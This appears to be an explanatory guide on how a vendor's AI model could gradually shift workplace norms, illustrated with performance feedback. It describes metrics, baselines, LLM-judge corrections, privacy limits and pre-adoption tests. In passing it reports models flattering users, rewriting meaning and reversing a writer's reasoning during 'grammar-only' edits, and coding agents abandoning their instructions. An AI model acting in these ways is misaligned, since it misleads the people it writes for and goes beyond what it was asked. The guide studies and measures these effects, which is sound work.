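# Detecting value drift from a vendor's AI model in the workplace

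## What value drift is and how a vendor's model could cause it

Value drift in a workplace is a gradual, unchosen shift in what an organization's members treat as normal, reasonable or good. Writers on business ethics have started to apply the term to language models because much office writing now begins as a model's output. Most organizations buy access to a vendor's model instead of building their own, and that model's writing already tends toward a certain length, tone and layout. If staff pick up those tendencies, the organization's idea of a good email or a fair appraisal could change without anyone deciding to change it.

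A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that other products and organizations build on. The vendor is the company that supplies the model or a product built on it. The deployer is the organization that provides the vendor's model to its staff or customers. A default is what the model or product does when nobody has asked for anything else. A norm is a shared expectation in a workplace about how to do something properly.

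Bate and Lloyd (2026), who teach at the University of Auckland Business School, argue in *AI can slowly shift an organisation’s core principles* that an AI system's defaults can change an organization's norms. They object that guidance on responsible AI treats values as rules to be written down, built into the system and checked for compliance. Generative AI undermines this approach because it writes the texts in which an organization explains itself. When a confident, professional-sounding reason is available at once, they say, the standard for a "good reason" can change.

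They give three examples. A manager drafts performance feedback with AI to avoid a hard conversation, and the smoother text makes the manager's judgement harder to find. A policy team produces a balanced justification for a contested decision, and the real trade-offs become hard to see. A sole trader answers customers with instant AI replies until good service comes to mean speed rather than careful attention. Nobody breaks a rule in these cases, and the new practice spreads because it helps.

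Bate and Lloyd argue that values lie in routines, in what people notice and how they justify a choice, so using a tool that changes those routines also changes the values. They cite social media as a precedent, saying it changed what many younger people consider private. Research on workplace technology gives the idea some support. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, draws on older work to argue that tools are rarely neutral additions, and that generative AI changes what workers must document and justify.

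Bate and Lloyd's article is an opinion piece that offers scenarios and an analogy but no measurements. They are not asking for values to stay fixed. Kinder feedback, for example, might be better feedback. The problem with drift is that nobody chose the change.

### Performance feedback as a running example

Managers already use AI to write feedback. Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase had decided to let managers use AI to help write reviews, and that AI-written reviews were circulating whether or not employers approved.

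At a hypothetical engineering consultancy with a few hundred staff, managers customarily write each employee half a page of feedback twice a year. Each note names at least one real event and includes the words "I think". When a surveyor sent in a report late, her manager would once have written, "The Hadley report was nine days late and the client rang me before you did. I think you knew a week earlier and should have told me." Now he types a few facts into an AI assistant and gets four paragraphs under the headings Strengths, Areas for Growth and Next Steps. The draft mentions "occasional challenges with timeline management" instead of the Hadley report. It is polite and strictly true, but the surveyor can't tell from it what she did or who minded.

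The manager only wanted to save time, but the change affected several values. He used to spend forty minutes on a draft, partly typing and partly working out what he thought. Once a draft takes one minute, a colleague who still spends forty starts to look slow rather than conscientious. Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026), in *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, found something similar in workshops with 15 designers of software interfaces in the United States, Canada and South Korea. When the designers talked about efficiency, they also expressed concerns about responsibility, trust and autonomy. Because the sample was small and partly recruited through the researchers' own contacts, the study can show that such concerns exist at work, but not how common they are.

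Shortening a note also means choosing what matters. Suppose the note explains that the surveyor was late because a subcontractor sent bad data. Cutting that explanation makes the note crisper but less fair, because it leaves out her side of the story. Adding text can also do harm, since one sentence of judgement is hard to notice among three of encouragement.

Templates are harder to judge because they do some good. Fixed headings require a manager to find a strength in someone he dislikes, and they make reviews easier to compare. But they also make a thin observation look like a close one. AI drafting doesn't improve the managers' information, but a writer for the American Association for Physician Leadership argues that it makes reviews converge on one fluent, confident voice, so readers lose the variation that once separated careful evaluation from generic praise.

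A fluent answer can still show poor judgement. *Beacon* (2025), a study of flattery in language models, includes two contrasting replies to a manager who must review an employee going through a divorce. One recommends a positive review built around her potential. The other recommends honest feedback on the work, with support offered separately, because an inaccurate review would be unfair to her colleagues. The flattering reply scores higher for fluency (5 out of 5 against 4) but lower for critical thinking (2 against 5). A busy manager who judges a draft by how well it reads could easily prefer the flattering one.

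The technology doesn't make any of this inevitable. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a model set up to do the reverse for the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It prompted peer reviewers to replace vague comments with specific ones that authors could act on. The consultancy could likewise have its assistant ask for a date and an event before drafting anything.

### The layers between the model and the employee

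Whether it could do so depends on who controls what. At least four layers shape the draft that the surveyor's manager receives.

| Layer | Who controls it | Effect on a feedback draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Vendor; the deployer only through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), where the vendor offers it | General tone, readiness to criticize |
| Product settings | Vendor, sometimes with options for administrators and users | Default personality, memory of earlier chats |
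| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) | Deployer, or the software firm it buys from | "Half a page. Name one event." |
| Request | Employee | The facts, and any wish about tone |

Vendors publish rules for conflicts between these layers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, ranks instructions on five levels. Root and system rules come from OpenAI, and no customer can override them. Instructions from developers, meaning customers who build on OpenAI's models, rank next, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines. Tone, directness and length are all guidelines, so a deployer has wide freedom to change the features that matter here.

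OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points" and separates two kinds. Only an explicit instruction should change a default such as truthfulness, but context alone can change a default of style. Two managers at the consultancy, one chatty and one stiff, may therefore get drafts in different tones from the same model, even if neither asked for one.

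The deployer also cannot see every layer of instructions the model receives. OpenAI may insert its own system messages, and it notes that developers may not know these messages exist or what they contain. OpenAI's published rules cover the model, but staff use a product that also has features such as memory and custom instructions. OpenAI also says its released models do not yet fully follow the rules.

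Anthropic divides authority in a similar way, among itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and users. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask the company's Claude models to avoid even the white lies that many people consider kind, and they count a needlessly "wishy-washy" answer as a failure. A model that behaved as they intend might draft blunter feedback than the surveyor's manager wanted. The document acknowledges that training may fall short of its ideals, so reading it is not a substitute for testing the model.

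### Three links from default to norm

For a vendor's defaults to change what the consultancy regards as good feedback, three things have to happen:

1. The model's output differs from house practice.
2. Staff accept that output.
3. Staff come to expect text of that kind, or to write it unaided.

The whole chain is a hypothesis, and every link in it can break.

Evidence for a difference in output is the easiest to find. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 600 emails that people and models wrote in a game about human-resources problems. The models' emails were more formal, more empathetic and less varied than the people's. When models rewrote the human emails, they made them more formal and empathetic. These results don't establish that a model would write differently from the consultancy, because the comparison was with players of a game. A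 firm that already writes formal, warm feedback may find little difference, and a good system prompt may remove any that remains.

The direction of the gap also needs measuring. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) found that models wrote longer answers than real students did. On a reflection exercise, the models averaged between 1,578 and 2,329 characters, against 440 for the students, and on short-answer questions between 204 and 306, against 92. Students doing exercises are a poor proxy for managers writing reviews, but the result is enough to show that the common assumption that AI makes writing shorter is not a safe one. OpenAI's own guidance lists reasons for both longer and shorter answers, and leaves the balance to be decided case by case.

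Acceptance means that staff send the draft more or less as it came. Vendors make this easy. In its guidance, OpenAI tells its models to favor an "immediately usable artifact", such as a complete email, over a partial one, so the surveyor's manager gets something he could send at once. Acceptance fails if he rewrites the draft in his own voice or his colleagues reject it. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), one participant's team still expected someone to take meeting notes "the old fashioned way", even though an AI assistant was available. Participants consistently said that team norms influenced what they handed to AI. Norms can therefore keep staff from adopting a model's defaults, but they can also change to match those defaults.

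The last link makes the process value drift and not merely a change in documents, because it requires a change in people that persists when the tool is absent. This is why the difference between aided text (produced with the model's help) and unaided text (produced by the same person without it) matters. The manager might write "areas for growth" by hand on a day when the assistant is down. Or the head of personnel might send back a colleague's blunt, handwritten note as unprofessional, although it would have passed two years earlier. These outcomes are separate because a person can pick up a phrase without thinking it better, or demand a style from others that he could not write himself.

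People may also keep two registers, as lawyers do when they draft contracts at work and write ordinary letters home. Some may tire of the assistant's style and deliberately write differently. Some apparent drift could also be strategic. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if models increasingly read and filter workplace email, writers may adapt to what the models reward. An employee who does that has changed how he writes, but perhaps not his view of what makes a good email. Whether staff converge in what they write and value without the assistant has to be studied directly, because documents in the model's style can't settle it, however many there are.

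An organization therefore has to establish separately whether the model changed, whether the text produced with it changed, and whether people's own norms changed.

### What can set the process off

Adopting a model is the obvious trigger for value drift. The consultancy switches on the assistant in January, and from then on the assistant writes the first draft of some feedback. Because the consultancy knows the start date, it can compare later feedback with older notes.

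A vendor's update can restart the process after users have settled in. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on May 28, 2026 the company changed GPT-5.5 Instant, under the same name, to give fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". On January 22 it had made an earlier model's default personality more conversational by changing the system prompt, which can be done without changing the trained model. In March it withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT and automatically moved existing conversations to their successors. A manager using ChatGPT could have found that the format of his feedback drafts changed between one round of reviews and the next, without his employer deciding to change anything. How much such a change affects finished work depends partly on how many users keep the new default.

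Growing reliance on an unchanged model is harder to spot. In the first year, the manager asks for help with two awkward reviews and edits both heavily. By the third year, he has the model draft all twelve and corrects only the names. His reviews and expectations have changed, but a test of the software would find no difference because the model and its settings are the same. In practice the triggers overlap. A firm that adopts a tool in January may receive an update in May while its reliance grows all year.

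Value drift differs from what engineers call model drift. They use that term for a decline in a model's performance after release, typically because its new inputs no longer resemble its training data, though some use it more loosely for any change in a hosted model's behavior. In both senses, the change is in the software or its inputs. Value drift is a change in a workplace's norms, which a stable model could cause and a drifting model might not.

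Similar terms have other meanings in the literature, which can mislead anyone searching it. Dakara, in an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines value drift as change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, without reference to the workplace. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* applies the phrase to summaries by a 2021 version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and reports that Australia's firearm policy was recast as a threat to liberty. Such a change between a source text and its summary could at most be the difference in output that starts a workplace effect. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) studies "goal drift", in which programming agents abandon their instructions during a task, most readily when those instructions conflict with values such as security or privacy.

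## Choosing what to measure and recording a baseline

Each of these questions compares the present with the past, so the consultancy needs a baseline, meaning a dated record of texts and practices. It also has to decide what to look for in that record. A claim like "Our feedback has become less candid" is too vague to check, because two people could read the same fifty reviews and reach opposite conclusions.

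### Turning "candid feedback" into indicators

An indicator is a feature that two readers can look for separately and usually agree about. To find indicators of candor, the consultancy could collect old notes that its managers consider candid and look for what they have in common. Given the consultancy's own customs, these notes probably name a specific fault and show who made the judgment. Length and hedging (softening a claim with words such as "perhaps") are easier to count but are weaker evidence of candor.

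Each indicator needs a written rule for classifying notes. A note counts as naming a specific fault if a stranger could tell from it what the employee did and on what occasion. It counts as naming the judge if it attributes the criticism to a person, such as the manager or a client. Two people should separately apply the rules to about thirty old notes, compare their answers and rewrite any rule that caused disagreement.

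The table applies these indicators and two standard text scores to the surveyor's late report, assuming the assistant wrote, "You had occasional challenges with timeline management this year."

| Indicator | Manager's old wording | Assistant's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Names a specific fault | Yes | No |
| Names who made the judgment | Yes | No |
| Words | 27 | 9 |
| Hedges | 1 ("I think") | 0 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 4.1 | 10.2 |
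| Formality score | 41 | 72 |

The hedging count gets the comparison backwards. "I think" often softens a claim, but managers at this firm use it when they stand behind a criticism. The assistant's sentence has no obvious hedge, yet it commits nobody to anything. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) counted hedges in 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They warn that a word list can be used to detect a hedge but can't be used to work out what the hedge does in the sentence.

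The better indicators can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Fewer reviews will name a fault in a year when fewer people do anything wrong. To allow for that, the consultancy can find missed deadlines in its project records and check how many of the matching reviews mention them.

Burd, Bremner and colleagues (2021) measured real performance feedback this way in *Gender bias and performance feedback*, using 46,176 responses about 4,328 senior managers in a British public-sector organization. They scored specificity with an algorithm trained on feedback that people had rated for concreteness, and they used word lists to count gender-stereotyped terms. Women received more specific comments than men on their strengths but less specific ones on what to improve. A separate model could still predict a manager's gender from differences in the feedback that neither measure had caught.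 A firm's indicators could likewise stay flat while its feedback changes in ways they don't measure.

None of these measures shows that feedback is useful. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews of scientific papers mentioned clarity and soundness more often. It suggests that such reviews may also be more template-like and less specific, but says that language measures alone can't settle whether a review is better. The consultancy could ask both the surveyor and her manager what he wants her to do differently, and compare their answers.

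### What the standard text measures miss

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures that a program can compute: word count, reading grade, formality and lexical diversity. The paper combines them to score how well a model follows requests about style, but each is useful alone.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates the US school grade that a reader would need:

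0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The grade-level score depends only on the length of words and sentences. The assistant's sentence scores six grades higher than the manager's because "occasional", "challenges" and "management" are long words, even though the manager's version contains far more information.

The formality score is calculated by adding the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, subtracting the percentages of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, then adding 100 and halving the result. A rude memo full of nouns therefore counts as formal. At the consultancy, the score would also rise if managers stopped writing "I think", so if it rises, someone should check whether reviews still show who made the judgment.

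Lexical diversity is the range of words in a text. The simplest measure divides the number of distinct words by the total, but that ratio falls as a text gets longer. The Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD) is less affected by length. A program reads until the ratio drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, then starts counting again. The score is the average length of these stretches. Chang and colleagues treat MTLD as valid only for texts of at least 50 words, which rules out short emails. Precise vocabulary and needless synonyms can also both raise the score, and MTLD doesn't separate them.

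These measures can all miss a repeated sentence pattern. "A positive attitude in a difficult year" and "a reliable colleague on a busy team" share only the word "a", but both have the same sequence of parts of speech: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) call such a sequence a template if it recurs often enough across a collection. They looked for sequences of four to eight parts of speech and kept the 100 most common. The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template. Because longer texts have more chances to contain one, they also divide the average number of templates per text by the average number of words per text.

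Using six-word templates, Shaib and colleagues found a template in 95% of models' summaries of movie reviews, against 38% of comparable human texts. For reviews of medical evidence, the gap was small, 88% for models and 83% for people, because people write those to a formula too. The method needs a collection of texts, and they tested it only in English. A high rate doesn't show that the writing is bad, since some documents ought to be formulaic.

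Embedding similarity scores how alike two texts are, using lists of numbers that represent their content. It can compare a draft with its rewrite, or one manager's reviews with another's. Two reviews may score as similar merely because both are about surveying, and a rewrite can score high even if one decisive detail has changed. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used embeddings to compare human and AI revisions of essays. The models' revisions shifted the essays' embeddings further than the human revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. Even when asked only for minimal or grammatical edits, the models frequently changed the writer's conclusion.

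### Checking a model that rates the reviews

A program can count syllables but can't easily tell whether a note names a specific fault, so the consultancy may want a language model to apply the rules to the reviews. Researchers who use a model this way commonly have people rate a sample, report good agreement between the people and the model, and then treat the model's scores as if people had given them.

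*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how this can fail, using 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained human raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics. Six language models then scored the essays, and their average agreed with the human scores at a kappa of 0.66. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.61 "substantial". Yet the models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics, because the models had slightly overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

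The same thing could happen in a comparison over time. Language models tend to give longer text higher ratings, so if reviews became shorter after employees started using the assistant, a model might rate them as less candid for that reason alone. Arawjo simulates a similar case, in which ratings from a model that favored long answers showed no benefit from a plainer writing style. Correcting those ratings with 15 human ratings per version revealed an improvement of 1.43 points out of 25.

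The correction is called prediction-powered inference. People rate a random sample from each group, and the average gap between their ratings and the model's is used to adjust the model's average for the whole group. Suppose the model gives old reviews 3.6 out of 5 for candor and new ones 3.2. If people agree with it about the old reviews but rate the new ones 0.4 higher, the apparent decline disappears. The method also widens the margin of error, because the gap is an estimate.

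Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per group, from raters who don't know which group a text came from. Anyone who adjusts the model's instructions should use different texts from the ones people rated, and should apply the correction even if the model's ratings seem to agree well with the human ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) adds that people should rate more of the kinds of text for which the model predicts human ratings poorly.

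For a small firm, the model may not be worth the trouble. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human ratings that a corrected analysis is worth:

n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N))

Here n is the number of texts that people rated, N is the total number of texts and ρ² is the squared correlation between the model's ratings and theirs. With 30 human ratings, 300 texts and a ρ² of 0.4, the result is about 47, so using the model adds the equivalent of 17 human ratings. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that corrected model scores can be more precise than human ratings alone, but only under some conditions. With a few hundred reviews, the consultancy would probably do better to have two people read a random sixty from each period.

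### Why spread matters as well as the average

Suppose the consultancy's reviews used to average 180 words, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 60. After a year with the assistant, they average 150 words, with a standard deviation of 25. The average has fallen by 17%, while the variance (the standard deviation squared) has fallen by 83%, from 3,600 to 625.

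Shorter texts usually vary less in length, but that explains only part of the drop in variance. If every manager had simply cut each review by 17%, the standard deviation would be 50 and the variance would have dropped by 31%. If lengths followed a bell curve, about one review in six used to exceed 240 words, and now almost none do. Those long reviews may have been the ones in which a manager explained a serious problem or gave the employee's side. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that managers had become a little more concise.

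The firm should also check whether variety has fallen between managers or within each manager's reviews. If different managers' reviews have become more alike, the assistant may have spread a common style. If each manager now writes the same amount about everyone, the reviews may no longer reflect the differences between employees.

The largest study of this kind of narrowing, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), covers seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts. Its main score, writing complexity, combines four measures of vocabulary with one of sentence structure. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

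The observational part follows Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer-science papers from 2018 onward. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance in writing complexity trended downward in all three, though it had already been falling in the abstracts. Estimated AI use helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not significantly for the news articles. The timing fits the idea that AI narrowed people's writing, but it can't rule out other causes.

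The experimental part isolates the effect of rewriting. The researchers took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish them under neutral instructions. They report that variance fell by 21–50% across datasets and models, although it rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. Content largely survived, with 87% of embedding similarities between original and rewrite above 0.95. But models can change an essay's conclusion during a light edit, so a firm shouldn't take a high similarity score as proof that every important detail remains. The models are also several generations old, and no writer chose which changes to keep. The experiment therefore shows how rewriting can change a set of texts, but doesn't establish how it affects the people who use it.

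People reporting such results can easily confuse spread with average. In the study that SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarized for journalists, the average of the complexity features rose after ChatGPT's release while their variance fell. The summary stated that AI use had reduced the complexity of language.

Kosch and colleagues studied 14,262 CHI papers and reached a different conclusion. Vocabulary within papers became more varied after 2023, and sentence rhythm did not become more uniform. Papers shared more phrases from 2021 to 2025, but that rise began before anyone writing them could have used ChatGPT, and it had reversed by 2026. The two studies partly measure different things, since each paper can use a wider vocabulary while papers as a group become more alike. Still, the CHI result is a good reason for a firm to measure its own documents instead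 of assuming they have converged.

### Sampling the documents and freezing the record

The consultancy should sample each team and document type separately. Shaib and colleagues' results for movie and medical reviews show how much the normal level of repetition depends on the kind of document. If the consultancy pooled performance reviews with client proposals, a busy year for proposals could look like a change in style. Answers within a single form can also change in different ways. When Burd and colleagues tested new instructions for reviewers, answers about overall performance became more specific and answers about strengths became less specific.

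A firm with four departments might draw 30 performance reviews and 30 client reports at random from each department for every year. Including several years before it adopted the assistant would let the firm see whether a trend had already begun. Kosch and colleagues found that words in CHI papers started getting longer around 2021–2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. They compared the most recent change with 37 earlier ones to judge whether it was unusual.

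They also describe two errors that a firm could easily repeat. An early version of their analysis included fewer papers from recent years than from older ones. A smaller set of papers offers fewer chances for a shared phrase, so this produced a false decline in repetition. They fixed it by using 25 papers from each year and the first 2,000 words of each. The publisher's copyright notice then distorted the results, because it appeared in most of the sampled papers from 2020 but few from 2019. At the consultancy, form labels and email signatures could have the same effect. The firm should remove them before measuring, but first record headings such as "Areas for Growth", since those may be part of what the assistant changed.

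Freezing the baseline means storing a dated copy that nobody can edit, along with the coding rules and the exact version of every program and model used to score it. A newer embedding model could give the same two reviews a different similarity score. Human raters' idea of candor may also drift, so that they pass a vague note in 2028 that they would have failed in 2026. To detect this, the firm can mix some baseline notes, with dates removed, into each later batch and check whether their scores have changed.

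### When staff already use AI

Many firms will start measuring after some employees have begun to use AI, with or without permission. A baseline drawn from last month's reviews may then already contain the AI style the firm wants to detect, which would make the change look smaller than it really was.

Light editing doesn't fully remove a model's style from a draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written drafts to sound more like themselves, but the edited texts were still closer in style to the model's writing than to what people wrote without it.

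The firm also can't reliably filter out AI-assisted documents. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites evidence that AI detectors become less accurate on human writing that a model has revised. Lists of telltale words go out of date quickly. In the CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Detectors can also wrongly flag people who write in less standard varieties of English, so the firm shouldn't use them to accuse anyone.

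The best substitute is usually an archive from before November 2022, although the firm's staff, clients and forms may have changed since then. An anonymous survey can show how people use AI now. It should distinguish asking for information from asking for a draft, because *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that people who used a model only to look things up kept their own voice. If the firm has no archive from before staff used AI, it can measure change from current practice, as long as it labels the baseline as a mix of AI-assisted and unassisted work.

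### Legal limits and less intrusive methods

A performance review contains personal data about both its subject and its author. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a lawful basis to analyze reviews, must respect the purpose for which it collected the data, and may use only the data it needs. Consent is a doubtful basis, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Systematic monitoring may also require a formal impact assessment beforehand.

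Staff may have a right to be consulted or to share in the decision. In Germany, management needs the works council's agreement, where one exists, before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. It told national courts to consider whether the employer had given notice and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Rules differ between countries, so a firm should take local legal advice before collecting any data.

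Deleting names is often not enough to keep people anonymous. Anyone at the consultancy who remembers the Hadley report would recognize the surveyor. Writing style also carries information about the writer. Sourati and colleagues could predict authors' personality, politics and gender from their texts better than chance, even after a model had rewritten them. The firm should therefore agree in advance which indicators it will compute, and rule out other analyses and any use of the results to appraise individual managers. That promise also helps keep the data reliable, since managers who feel watched may add a token fault to every review.

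In many cases the firm can invent an employee instead of reading real reviews. It can give every manager the same page of facts about this employee and ask for half a page of feedback, once with the assistant and once without. Everyone then responds to the same events, and real appraisals stay private. However, managers know it is an exercise and may take more care than usual.

If the firm needs real documents, personnel staff who already handle the reviews can apply the coding rules and pass on only team totals, leaving out very small teams. The firm could also ask for volunteers, though confident writers may be more likely to volunteer. It should leave private messages and chats out of the baseline, because it can answer most of the same questions using reviews and client reports.

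## Testing a model's defaults before adopting it

The baseline shows how the consultancy's own people write. Before buying an assistant, the firm can test how each candidate writes when nobody asks for a particular style, and measure how far the results differ from the baseline. A vendor's demonstration won't show this, because the vendor chooses the tasks and the audience has nothing to compare the drafts with. For example, "Occasional challenges with timeline management" looks like competent prose to a reader who can't compare it with the manager's own note about the Hadley report.

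### The paired-task test

The firm picks about forty of the baseline notes that managers wrote without AI, including some awkward ones. For each, someone other than the author lists the facts the manager had at the time. For the surveyor, the list would give the date the Hadley report was due, the date it arrived, the client's phone call and the subcontractor's bad data. It should also include a few things the manager left out, because choosing what to mention is part of writing feedback. It shouldn't include the manager's phrases, because a model could copy them.

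If the trial terms allow it, a tester then gives each candidate the list and the request "Write this employee's performance feedback", without specifying length, tone or layout. Because a model can name the Hadley report in one draft and omit it from the next, the tester sends each request five times, each time in a new conversation with the memory feature off. Forty tasks, five runs and three candidates produce 600 drafts. A program can count the words in all of them, while two people read a random sample for the indicators that need judgment, such as whether the draft names a specific fault.

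For each task, the firm averages the five drafts and subtracts the figure for the original note. Both texts concern the same employee in the same year, so an unusually good or bad year can't explain the difference. Suppose the original notes average 180 words, candidate A's drafts 310 and candidate B's 205. To judge whether 25 extra words matter, the firm can ask a few managers who don't know the employees to write feedback from the same lists, then measure how much their lengths differ. If two managers typically differ by 40 words, candidate B's 25-word gap is smaller than the usual gap between managers, while candidate A's 130-word gap is much larger.

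These extra human notes also make the test fairer. The original author remembered the surveyor's year, while the model had only a list, so part of any gap may come from missing information rather than the model's defaults.

Colleagues who didn't write the notes then compare a staff note with a model's draft about the same employee, in random order and without labels. They judge which text better fits the way the firm gives feedback and which would help the employee more. They may find the model's drafts unlike the firm's but more useful. The firm could then choose to change its practice, which wouldn't be drift.

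The organizers should remove names and any offer to revise the draft, but keep the headings and length, which are part of the default. They should also mix in some pairs of two staff notes, so raters can't assume a machine wrote one note in each pair. A rater with no preference would choose the staff note in about 20 of 40 comparisons. A result of 27 or more, or 13 or fewer, would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

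### Tone and taking a position

Nguyen and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with their HR email game. The player had to deal with five situations:

- refuse a new engineer a private office
- reconcile two marketers who had missed their deadlines
- persuade a remote worker with a new baby to return to the office
- find out why a long-serving database engineer was unhappy
- get a dismissed engineer to reflect on his mistakes before the company rehired him

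Gemini 3 Flash rated each paragraph from 1 to 7 for empathy and for formality, and the models' emails clustered near the top of both scales. When models rewrote people's emails, the ratings moved toward that cluster, and the emails that started furthest from it changed the most. For example, one player told the remote worker that the employer was "a very rigid company", and Claude 3.5 Haiku's version opened by congratulating him on his newborn son.

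Most readers would probably call that change an improvement, but the player hadn't made it. Some of the players were also annoyed after several failed attempts, so they may have written more bluntly than HR staff would. The researchers checked the tone ratings against human ratings on only four emails. The consultancy would learn more about its own case from its own forty tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a model could write curtly on request. They asked Qwen 3 30B, a fairly small model, to rewrite emails to score 1 out of 7 on both scales. It failed until they added examples of curt emails written by people. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. Without examples, curt human emails had a perplexity of 39.0, against about 2.5 for the model's own attempts. With examples, the perplexity of the human emails fell to 10.8.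 A stronger model may not share this limit, but the consultancy can check by requesting a few very blunt notes from each candidate, even if it would never send them.

A draft can also match the firm's tone while avoiding a judgment. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, to use as they liked, and the other 45 had no model. Of the 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and 27 used it heavily. The proportion of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the control group.

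That figure calls for caution because, although access to the model was assigned at random, people chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. It also depends on another model, GPT-4o, which classified the essays as for, against or neutral. Still, the finding suggests that the paired-task test could usefully record whether a draft states an overall judgment of the employee's work. A review that lists three strengths and three areas for growth can easily leave that judgment out.

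The heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with the result as people who had written without a model. The consultancy could therefore miss the change if it only asks managers in a trial whether they like the assistant.

### The minimal-edit test

Many managers will write the note themselves and use the assistant only to tidy it. To test how the model handles this, the firm takes thirty finished notes, adds five grammatical errors to each of twenty, and leaves ten clean. It tells the model, "Correct the grammar. Change nothing else." The firm then uses a document-comparison tool to count the errors the model fixed and the unrequested changes it made. The ten clean notes should come back unchanged.

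Someone should also read every altered sentence that states a fault, a judgment or a reason. For example, the surveyor's manager wrote that she "should have told me". If the model changes "should" to "could", it alters only one word in 27 but removes the criticism.

The evidence that models alter meaning during light edits comes mainly from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. Its editing test used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised after comments from human experts. The researchers had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku revise the same first drafts.

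In one grammar edit, Claude reversed a student's reasoning but kept the conclusion. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps" and added a condition about efficient implementation.

The study's "minimal" edits are weaker evidence than their name implies, because the models were asked to rewrite the essay at a similar word count and did roughly that. When they were asked to revise the essay for grammar, the meaning changed much less. Measured with one embedding model, the average shift in meaning was 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the same models' "minimal" rewrites.

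Even some of the grammar result may come from mixed instructions. In the main comparison, models told to fix grammar also received the experts' comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. When the researchers left the comments out, the shift from grammar edits fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5-mini, as measured by a second embedding model. The consultancy should give the grammar instruction alone and keep any reviewer's comments out of the conversation.

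The "minimal" rewrites are still informative because a busy manager is more likely to type "tidy this up" than to forbid every other change. In these rewrites, the models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. Students revising their own essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. At a firm where "I think" shows who made a judgment, losing a third of the pronouns could matter a great deal. The firm should run the test twice, once with the strict instruction and once with "Tidy this up". If the first causes few side effects and the second many, the risk lies mainly in how staff phrase the request.

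### Testing the model as a reader

The consultancy might also use the assistant to summarize reviews for a promotion panel or to score employees' accounts of their own work. How the model tends to interpret text would then matter too.

In the HR game, GPT-4o played the recipients and judged whether each email had achieved its goal. People passed 23.5% of the time. Kimi K2 passed 54% of the time and Qwen 3 passed 48%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored between 22% and 28%. Some combinations of person and model did better than either alone. In the private-office scenario, for example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 40% of the time with their own emails and almost always when they rewrote a person's email.

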